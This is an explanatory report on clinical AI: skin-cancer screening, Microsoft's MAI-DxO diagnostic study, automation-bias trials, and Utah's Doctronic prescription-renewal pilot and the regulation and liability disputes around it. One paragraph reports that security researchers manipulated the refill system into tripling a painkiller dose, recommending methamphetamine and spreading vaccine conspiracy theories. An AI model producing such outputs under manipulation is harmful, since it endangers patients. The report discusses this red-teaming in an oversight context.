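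Some hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) use a program called DERM, made by Skin Analytics, to assess patients whom family doctors have urgently referred with suspected skin cancer. A member of staff photographs the mole or patch of skin through a magnifying lens on a smartphone. The program sends suspicious cases to a dermatologist. Where a hospital uses it autonomously, patients whose mole or patch it classifies as harmless can go home without a dermatologist seeing the picture. In May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, conditionally recommended DERM for three years while hospitals gather more evidence.

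Almost any program like this looks good when judged by the share of people it sends home who turn out to be healthy. If two in every hundred patients have melanoma, a program that sends everybody home is right 98% of the time. Hospitals also need to know how many of the melanomas the program caught, which requires following up the people it sent home.

All these systems use escalation, which saves a lot of specialists' time because most people who go for screening are healthy. But it doesn't help patients whom a program mistakenly clears with high confidence.

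### Harder diagnoses

Looking for one disease in a photograph is much easier than working out why somebody is ill. Microsoft built its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) for the harder task and published the results in *Science* in October 2026. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, had already described the method.

MAI-DxO makes a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks tests that would distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. After each round of debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

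The researchers tested the panel on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each began with two or three sentences about a patient. A second program, the gatekeeper, held the full case file and disclosed a finding only when the panel or a human doctor asked for it. If they ordered a test the patient had never had, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would have hinted that they were on the wrong track. A third program marked the final diagnosis out of five. A score of four or more counted as correct, on the grounds that such a diagnosis would have led to largely the same treatment.

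One of the patients was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had secretly drunk hand sanitiser. An ordinary language model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered from the start that the patient might have swallowed something toxic in the hospital. It asked about hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a blood test and got the diagnosis right for $795.

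The published study added 325 cases from emergency department records. The scores below come from ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), except the score for doctors working without references, which comes from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | General doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% with reference materials, 22% without |
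| 325 from emergency departments | 80.3% | 46.8% |

These differences are large and hard to explain by the model having memorized the cases. In the earlier version, MAI-DxO did just as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the language model's training had ended. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a similar result from a study in which an OpenAI model, given patients' profiles and histories, was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

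The comparison still puts the doctors at some disadvantage. Letting them look things up raised their score by 14 points, so the test conditions matter. In the earlier version, they were all generalists working alone, and they spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. In a real hospital, they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with a single doctor or a whole hospital team.

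A more serious limitation is that none of the journal cases involved a healthy patient, or one with a minor complaint that would have gone away by itself. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure false positives. In a trial without healthy people, IDx-DR could score 100% by flagging everyone. Family doctors see many tired patients, most of whom have no disease. A system that diagnoses rare diseases too readily could do those patients a lot of harm, yet it would lose no marks in this test.

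The simulated patients were also unusually cooperative. The gatekeeper answered the question about hand sanitiser truthfully because it had the case file, whereas a real patient who has been secretly drinking sanitiser may well deny it. Somebody also has to notice when a patient is confused, or frightened of the relative who came along.

General-purpose chatbots also struggle to list the range of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes an April 2026 study in which all 21 models, including GPT-5, got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but did poorly at this task. Newer models may do better. The list matters because a doctor uses it before the test results are in, and because anyone checking a chatbot's answer would want to know what else it had considered.

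Microsoft's next step is a study of real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes reports that patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who evaluated the same people independently. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the study will test how well the tool sorts patients in the emergency waiting room by urgency. That should show how the tool performs on people who have little wrong with them.

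### Doctors with AI to help them

In an early trial, doctors using AI did worse than AI alone, although the two together ought to do better than either if they make different mistakes. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. They scored 76%, and the doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls the results "sobering for proponents of human–AI collaboration".

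GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is mostly of historical interest, but the doctors' behaviour may have changed less. GPT-4 alone diagnosed better than they did, yet having access to it barely helped them. One reason is that the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case with a carefully written prompt, while the doctors typed whatever occurred to them. The doctors were also making their own diagnoses with a chatbot available, which is not quite the same as supervising it.

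Later trials were more encouraging. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors decided on tests and treatment as information arrived gradually, and those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it. Doctors seem to benefit much more when they are trained to use the AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial by researchers at LUMS, a university in Lahore, with 60 Pakistani doctors who had all taken a course on using language models. Those with access to a model scored about 71%, against 43% for those without, and the AI alone scored higher than both groups.

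### When the advice is wrong

Doctors can gain a lot from AI just by agreeing with it when it is right, but a supervisor also has to notice when it is wrong. In the summer of 2025 a second Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had also been trained in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor got six cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, and the others scored 85%.

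The trial had no group of doctors working without AI, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better without it. It shows only that, as expected, they did worse with bad advice than with good advice. But these were trained doctors who were free to ignore the advice, and its errors still ended up in their answers.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues that gives a better idea of what a supervisor adds. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build up the radiologists' confidence in the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong.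 For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

These figures make it possible to work out when a reviewer improves on a program. Suppose that the program is right in a fraction *a* of cases. The reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of its errors, but also spoils a fraction *s* of its correct answers. After the review, the fraction of correct answers is

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

The review helps only if the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil, which means (1 − *a*)*c* must be greater than *as*. For the most experienced radiologists, *c* was 45.5% and *s* was 17.7%. If those rates stayed the same whatever the program's accuracy, 1,000 mammograms would turn out like this.

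| Right before review | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 182 | 106 | 676 |
| 700 | 137 | 124 | 713 |
| 800 | 91 | 142 | 749 |
| 950 | 23 | 168 | 805 |

Review by the best radiologists improves diagnostic accuracy if the program is right less than about 72% of the time, and reduces it if the program is right more often. Review by the least experienced radiologists starts to reduce accuracy at a much lower threshold. If the program is right 70% of the time, as in the last 40 mammograms, their review would lower accuracy to about 62%.

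In practice the rates would not stay the same. Radiologists would probably trust a program more after seeing it get 950 answers right, so they would spoil fewer of its good answers but catch fewer of its mistakes. The table also gives all errors equal weight. If each of the 23 corrections saves a life and each of the 168 spoiled answers leads to an unnecessary second scan, the review is well worth having. Some of the disagreements in the study were probably between neighbouring points on the scale, which might not change what happens to the patient.

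Supervision gets harder to justify as programs improve, because when there are fewer errors to find, even a slight tendency for doctors to overrule correct diagnoses does more harm than good. Some people conclude that the law should eventually let AI practise medicine by itself, which is the idea behind proposals to license it.

### Losing the skill to supervise

A supervisor's ability to catch errors can also decline through lack of practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI that highlights possible adenomas (bowel growths that can turn into cancer) on the screen during the examination. It compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop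 of 60 patients per 1,000.

The 19 doctors in the study were all experienced, so the result can't be explained by beginners failing to learn. However, the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres were also busier by then. The study gives good reason to worry that the doctors lost skill, but it falls well short of proving it.

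If the effect is real, it matters most when a hospital has to switch off a faulty program and its staff must do the work themselves. Airlines have pilots practise flying by hand for much the same reason, and a hospital could set aside some examinations for doctors to do without AI. Those patients might get a slightly worse examination, and the hospital would presumably have to tell them so.

### When a supervisor helps

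A supervisor is most useful when they have information that the program lacks. A doctor who has examined the patient may find that the record is wrong, or smell alcohol on a man who denies drinking. A doctor who sees only the text given to the program can add much less. Having a family doctor approve each result from IDx-DR would be pointless for the same reason, since most family doctors can't read retinal photographs and so couldn't check the results.

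Doctors also have to be able to check the program's answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its answer is harder to verify, and that trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with its mistakes. Explanations from the program don't reliably help, and sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more. A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the program's can at least notice when the two disagree, but this takes as long as working without AI. Sparrow and Hatherley argued in 2019 that doctors who do not want to become "handmaidens" to diagnostic AI would have to confirm its decisions by thinking them through themselves. A hospital that buys AI to save time is unlikely to give doctors the time to do this.

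An AI can also check a doctor's work. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, did this with a tool called AI Consult. Clinicians saw patients as usual while a language model read their notes in the background. The tool showed a green light if it found no problem, a yellow one for a minor concern and a red one for something potentially dangerous. Clinicians had to look at a red warning before going on, but they still made the decision.

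Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where some clinicians had a tool that used a model from OpenAI, a collaborator on the study. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Clinicians with the tool also set off fewer red warnings over time, which suggests that they were learning from it.

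Under this arrangement, clinicians have usually formed a view before they see the AI's comments, so they are less tempted to copy its answer. The AI also reviews every record, which no senior doctor has time to do. Its comments can still lead a clinician to abandon a correct decision, and clinicians who see too many false warnings will start dismissing them. Penda had to coach its staff and adjust the warnings before people used the tool properly.

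Fewer documented errors may not mean healthier patients. The study found no significant difference in how many patients later said they were not feeling better. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so only a very large study could detect the benefit to the few whom a better decision would have helped. Penda has since worked with PATH, a global health organisation, on a randomised trial to directly measure patients' outcomes.

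## Utah's AI prescription renewals

Renewing a prescription looks much easier than diagnosing an illness, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system take part in renewal decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system belongs to the company Doctronic and covers about 190 common drugs. Doctors approve every renewal at first, and if all goes well they will eventually check only a sample. Much of the argument about the pilot is over whether renewals are routine. Doctronic and the state regard most of them as routine work that software can take over, while the state's medical licensing board thinks each one is a new medical decision.

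### How a renewal works

Suppose Carol takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, has no refills left and lives two hours from her doctor. Utah's contract with Doctronic sets out what happens if she turns to the company instead. All the parties signed it in October 2025, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy still publishes it under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*.

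1. Carol gets a notice that she is dealing with AI, with an explanation of how Doctronic will use her data and where she can complain. She has to acknowledge it before going on.
2. She opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside company.
3. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and the dose, and checks that the name on the label is hers.
4. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a database of the prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
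5. Carol answers questions about why she takes lisinopril, how well it is working, side effects, allergies, symptoms, her other medicines, and any recent illnesses or blood tests.
6. The software applies clinical guidelines to her answers. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor.

Carol can ask for a doctor at any point. Her pharmacist can see that the order came from an AI system and can also refer it to a doctor. The software is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, and Carol must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

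Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and that patients the software does not clear can have a free video visit with a doctor. The company says the fee covers identity checks and retrieving records, although the agreement promised that identity checks would be free for users. Most renewals take a few minutes, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*.

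Carol's own doctor isn't involved in this process, and nobody takes her blood pressure. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist could measure the blood pressure of someone asking for lisinopril, whereas Doctronic can't. Carol might mention in her answers that she felt dizzy if her blood pressure had fallen too low, but if it had risen, she would probably feel nothing and tell the software she was fine.

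### What the state gave up and what it kept

Utah law lets only licensed professionals prescribe. The state made an exception through a regulatory sandbox, in which a government suspends certain rules for a company while the company tests something under agreed conditions. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs the sandbox. The office needed the agreement of the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the licensing laws.

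The Division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, as long as the company keeps to the agreed renewals. It also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being named on a prescription and relying on the software, provided that the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The state also excused Doctronic from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to the patient. If Carol had a stroke, her family might want to know what the software asked and what she answered. Doctronic must log each decision for review, but unlike an online doctor, it does not have to give her a record.

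The state kept every law it did not expressly waive. The agreement "does not waive or modify any legal remedies available to any individual harmed", so Carol could still sue. Doctronic has to report to the Office every month, and either can end the pilot at any time for any reason. Doctronic also has to cover any claims against the Office or the Division that arise from its work, so the state took on very little financial risk.

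In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assures patients that there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and that the licensing standards for the doctors named on prescriptions are untouched. That is hard to reconcile with the promise not to discipline them. The promise is reasonable, since it would be unfair to take away a doctor's licence over a renewal that the doctor never saw. It protects the doctor from becoming a moral crumple zone, blamed for the software's mistakes. But it also means that the doctor's name on Carol's prescription is a much weaker guarantee than it would be on an ordinary one, even though she could still sue the doctor.

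*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) quotes Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Strictly speaking, the state has only agreed not to enforce its law against one company for a limited time, which is much easier to reverse than a licence.

### From prior approval to sampling

The agreement reduces doctors' supervision in three phases.

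| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, after they have gone to the pharmacy |

In phase three Doctronic must also analyse its escalated cases every quarter and its overall performance every year. The agreement requires doctors to check every case in phase two, although one description of the pilot puts the figure at only 10%.

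The Office has since lengthened the first phase. Each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office has approved the move. In January, Medical Economics had already described a review of 250 decisions per drug class, so Doctronic may have planned this before the state wrote it into the contract. The rule is sensible because 250 good decisions about blood pressure pills are very little evidence of how well the system handles blood thinners.

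If doctors reviewed 250 renewals in a group and found no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Another 1,000 reviews without a dangerous error would lower that limit to about 0.24%. In phase three, most errors would go unreviewed. If Doctronic handled 10,000 renewals in a year and ten were dangerous, even a random check of 10% would have only about a 65% chance of including any of the ten.

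### How often doctors agreed

Officials and the company have quoted three different rates of agreement between the software and doctors, and they measure different things.

Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce had previously given the highest figure, over 99%, for Doctronic's prescription recommendations. It probably comes from a study that Doctronic submitted with its application, which compared the software with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. Their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases, although their leading diagnoses matched in only 81%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. More importantly, people seeking urgent care mostly have new problems, so the study is weak evidence about renewing old prescriptions.

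The other two rates, 91% and 97%, come from the pilot's first five months, for which the state published results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the remaining cases, the first doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the request. At least one of the two doctors thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

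The software escalated the other 28% of requests. Doctors thought 69% of these escalations were right and the rest were too cautious. For every 1,000 requests, the approximate results were:

| Software's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Doctor agreed | 193 |
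| Escalate | Doctor thought it too cautious | 87 |

Both rates are correct, but 91% is a better guide to what a single supervising doctor would have decided. A second opinion could only raise the rate, because second doctors saw only cases the first had questioned. If they had rechecked the 655 cases that the first doctor approved, they would presumably have objected to a few. The second doctors agreed with the software in about two thirds of the disputed cases, well below the usual 91%, so the first doctors' doubts had some basis.

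All the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If that information didn't include Carol's fainting, the doctor reviewing her case wouldn't know about it.

Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more of the requests it escalated unnecessarily. That would help some patients, but the system would probably also approve some requests that a doctor should review. The Office says it writes its agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". That is hard to believe, because this company charges $4 for a renewal and gives a free video visit, normally priced at $39, to patients whom the software does not clear.

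### Safety and benefits so far

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk of each disagreement between its software and its doctors, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". This is mildly reassuring, but a patient who falls ill because of an outdated prescription may never realize that the prescription was the cause.

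Later figures were less impressive. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October 2026. According to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

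The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 renewals that patients requested, or about a quarter at most. That seems low for software that recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Some patients may have given up or failed the identity check before the software could recommend anything, and doctors may have handled other requests themselves.

If doctors reviewed about 600 renewals, the 13 they flagged were about 2%, close to the 3% that neither doctor supported in the May figures. While doctors approve every renewal in advance, they can stop a flagged one before it reaches the pharmacy. At the same rate, about 20 patients in phase two would have a prescription sent out before their doctor objected to it.

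These numbers would mean more if we knew how many ordinary renewals would pass the same test. The agreement's benchmarks measure only how often the software and doctors agree. Two doctors reviewing 600 renewals approved by a busy clinic might well object to 13 of them too.

There is even less evidence of benefit. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that Americans' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting prescriptions. But his 30% includes people who can't afford the drug, and a renewal doesn't make it cheaper. In its three-month report, the Office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of the measurements for later phases.

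The pilot appears to have stayed in phase one longer than Doctronic expected. Perrone reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after the partnership began. If only renewals completed by the AI count towards the 250 needed in each group, at most two groups could have reached that number by the end of September. The Office has not announced a move to phase two in its published answers about the refill pilots. The original term ended in October 2026 and did not renew automatically. In November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients, so the Office presumably extended the term.

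### The dispute with the medical board

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the medical board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In their letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026), they complained that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They argued that a doctor must reassess the patient at every refill, because the patient may need a different dose or have developed side effects. Without reassessment, patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, who is a doctor and a pharmacist, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's condition has changed after six months.

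The state refused the next day. The directors of the Division and the Office replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating safely. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggested changes. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory, and complained that it should have approved its letter at a public meeting.

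That is a good answer about phase one, but the licensing board was objecting to renewals without a doctor's assessment. A good safety record while doctors approve renewals in advance doesn't show what will happen once they stop. Leaving the board to learn of the pilot from the news was also a poor start, particularly as Perrone reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

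The letter came a little over a month after security researchers announced that they had tricked the system behind the refill service into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication, recommending methamphetamine as a treatment and spreading conspiracy theories about vaccines. According to Axios, the researchers said that flaws remained even after they had warned Doctronic. The Office replied in its three-month report that the pilot's guardrails made harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard limits stopped the system from dispensing controlled substances. That seems fair for Carol, who has no reason to trick the software into giving her the wrong dose, but it is less reassuring about people who want drugs they shouldn't have.

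Relations have improved since then. The board has set up a working group on AI, which meets regularly with the Office and comments on new proposals before the state approves them.

### The missing health records

Doctors outside the state government have also disagreed about the pilot. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2026, was fairly favourable and called the safeguards meaningful. *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, by Jaiswal and colleagues, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August, was more critical. They point out that nothing in the public documents shows that the system can access a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes. They argue that escalation can't make up for this because "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic).

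The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had examined the same problem on 6 May in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The Office acknowledged that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received but little about the patient's health. A full medical record might show failing kidneys, a new pregnancy or a bad reaction to a single dose. It might also show that a hospital had told Carol to stop taking lisinopril, even though her prescription still looked active in the pharmacy data.

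The Office argued that ordinary renewals often rely on no more than this. In many clinics, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give a 30-day emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. But the Office also admits in the memorandum that this comparison is "not a complete defense". A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Doctronic's renewals are also for long-term illnesses, where a patient's past results matter most.

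The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or hold a free video appointment first. It rejected this because it would shut out patients who decline an appointment and have no record that Doctronic can obtain. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care doctor, and they are among those the service could help most. Instead, the Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book an appointment, and note their reasons if they refuse both.

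One of its main reasons was that the list of drugs already excluded those for which records matter most, but the rest of the memorandum undermines this. The Office says the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes requiring Doctronic to have current laboratory results on file before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It also proposes a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. All three drugs were on the list, as was metformin, a diabetes drug for which the Office says kidney tests are relevant.

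The comparison with ordinary clinics is a better argument, and the medical board's letter seems to describe how renewals should work more than how they often do. Still, a doctor working through a queue of renewals can open the patient's record when something looks wrong, while Doctronic may not have a record to check.

The Office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list, and has since removed it along with butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. It proposed that patients on blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before every refill and see a doctor after about 90 days, and that people taking prednisone long term see one after 60 days. Its list of contract changes does not include the other proposals, although Doctronic could have adopted them without a contract change.

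### Who pays if a renewal causes harm

The state's agreement preserved Carol's right to sue, but Doctronic tried to take much of it away in its terms of service. According to the May memorandum, the terms said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months for the fees to exceed $200. If a court enforced the cap, the most that the company would have to pay almost any patient for a stroke or a serious bleed was therefore $200.

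The Office asked Doctronic to remove its denial of malpractice liability entirely. It also wanted Doctronic to stop denying a doctor–patient relationship in the renewal service and to lift the cap for claims about renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgment for which doctors are liable.

The company does not seem to have made these changes promptly. Jaiswal and colleagues reported on 31 August that the terms still denied the relationship and capped damages, and that they required patients to take disputes to individual arbitration. The Office lists only two changes to Doctronic's contract: the new rule about groups of medicines and the removal of the two drugs. But elsewhere in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it says that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The agreement Doctronic signed in 2025 contains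 no such ban, so the Office may have imposed it later or may be describing its newer contracts.

Doctronic also says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). The Office says companies in the programme must carry such insurance or insure themselves. Liability insurance covers only what a company legally owes, so if a court held Carol to a cap of $200, a policy worth millions would probably not get her any more. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts had not worked out who was responsible, mostly because nobody had yet brought the question to them.

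Jaiswal and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary renewal, for which one licensed, insured doctor is clearly responsible. With an AI renewal, a patient might have to deal with the developer, a contracted doctor, the state, the pharmacy and the terms they accepted. This looks like Kiener's abundance of responsibility. Each party can say that another is responsible, and the patient may not have a medical record to show what happened.

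### The pilots of October 2026

Utah expanded the experiment on 5 October. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the new projects range from prescription renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Three companies now have renewal pilots: Doctronic, August AI and Legion Health, which already had an agreement by April. The pilots cover from about 20 to about 200 drugs, depending on the company. In the first phase of each pilot, a doctor must review every refill the AI recommends before it reaches the pharmacist. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

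The acne pilot goes further, because the AI makes the diagnosis and issues the first prescription. Nolla Health, which makes the AI, may diagnose and treat only mild acne, using creams and other skin treatments that the state has approved in advance. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that prices start at $4.99 a month and that doctors will conduct three stages of review. ABC News covered the launch that week in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

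KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) notes that doctors must still review every acne case. The Office says that when a pilot involves diagnosis, a licensed clinician reviews the AI's work before it changes anyone's care. Its pilots usually start this way and move to lighter monitoring only once the AI has reached a set rate of agreement with clinicians. Acne is a sensible place to start because a patient can usually stop using the wrong cream easily, but a doctor still needs to notice when a spot isn't acne.

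The state has also learned from the trouble over Doctronic's terms. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from disclaiming or limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. Nolla had to submit its terms to the Office before opening to patients. The contract's clause preserving the right to sue is narrower than Doctronic's, because it refers only to people who are physically harmed.

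On 24 November the Office published a draft law for the 2027 legislative session that would set rules for clinical AI in general. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's three classes of system. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts before a provider has reviewed the case but must follow an approved protocol. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review, which the draft defines as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient.

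By that definition, doctors meaningfully review Doctronic's renewals in phase one if they read each case. In phase two they would still look at every renewal, but their review would not be meaningful, because Carol could collect her pills before anyone checked whether she should still be taking them.

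## Proposals to license AI as a clinician

Utah let Doctronic renew prescriptions by promising not to enforce its licensing law against the company. Some doctors, academics and lobbyists want a more permanent arrangement, in which regulators would license AI much as they license doctors and nurses. Their proposals differ on whether the program or the company should hold the licence and how hard it should be to get one. Most doctors' organisations want a doctor to stay in charge, however capable the program is.

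### Clearing a device and licensing a practitioner

In the United States, the FDA treats medical software as a device. A company states what its product is for, and the FDA decides whether it is safe and effective enough for that use. IDx-DR, for example, may only look for diabetic retinopathy in certain adults. A licence, by contrast, covers a whole scope of practice. The state checks a new family doctor's training and exam results, then lets her treat any patient without restricting her to a list of diagnoses. A board can suspend her if she treats patients badly.

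*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) argues that the FDA's system for regulating medical devices doesn't suit generative AI. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. A language model can discuss a rash, interpret a blood test and suggest a dose in one conversation, so its maker would struggle to list every use in advance.

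Licensing AI would differ less from FDA device regulation than it might seem. The FDA can already take a dangerous device off the market, and a licence for software would have to list its permitted functions in far more detail than a doctor's does. The biggest difference is that, after granting a licence, a licensing board hears complaints about how a practitioner treated particular patients.

### Exams, residency and discipline

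Suppose a company wants its program to manage high blood pressure, so that it could change Carol's dose of lisinopril as well as renew her prescription. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the stages that Bressman and his co-authors propose.

1. The program takes national board examinations for AI, which test it on defined skills.
2. Accredited health systems try it on patients under supervision, as in a junior doctor's residency.
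3. It receives a licence that lists what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. For example, it might renew lisinopril alone but need a doctor's approval to change the dose.
4. Each hospital's AI committee decides which of the licensed functions to allow, and can switch the program off if its results fall below a set level.
5. Every year the program retakes updated tests, and the board reviews how it has performed with patients.
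6. A board investigates complaints. It can put the program on probation, demand a patch, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it records its actions in a public database.

Ideally, a new federal board would oversee the licensing of AI clinicians. The FDA could still assess programs before they reach patients, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline.

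The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable while the program had a restricted licence or did high-risk work. The developer would become liable once the program did lower-risk work with more autonomy. If Carol collapsed because a doctor had approved too high a dose, she would claim against the doctor and the clinic, but she would claim against the developer if the program had renewed the wrong prescription by itself.

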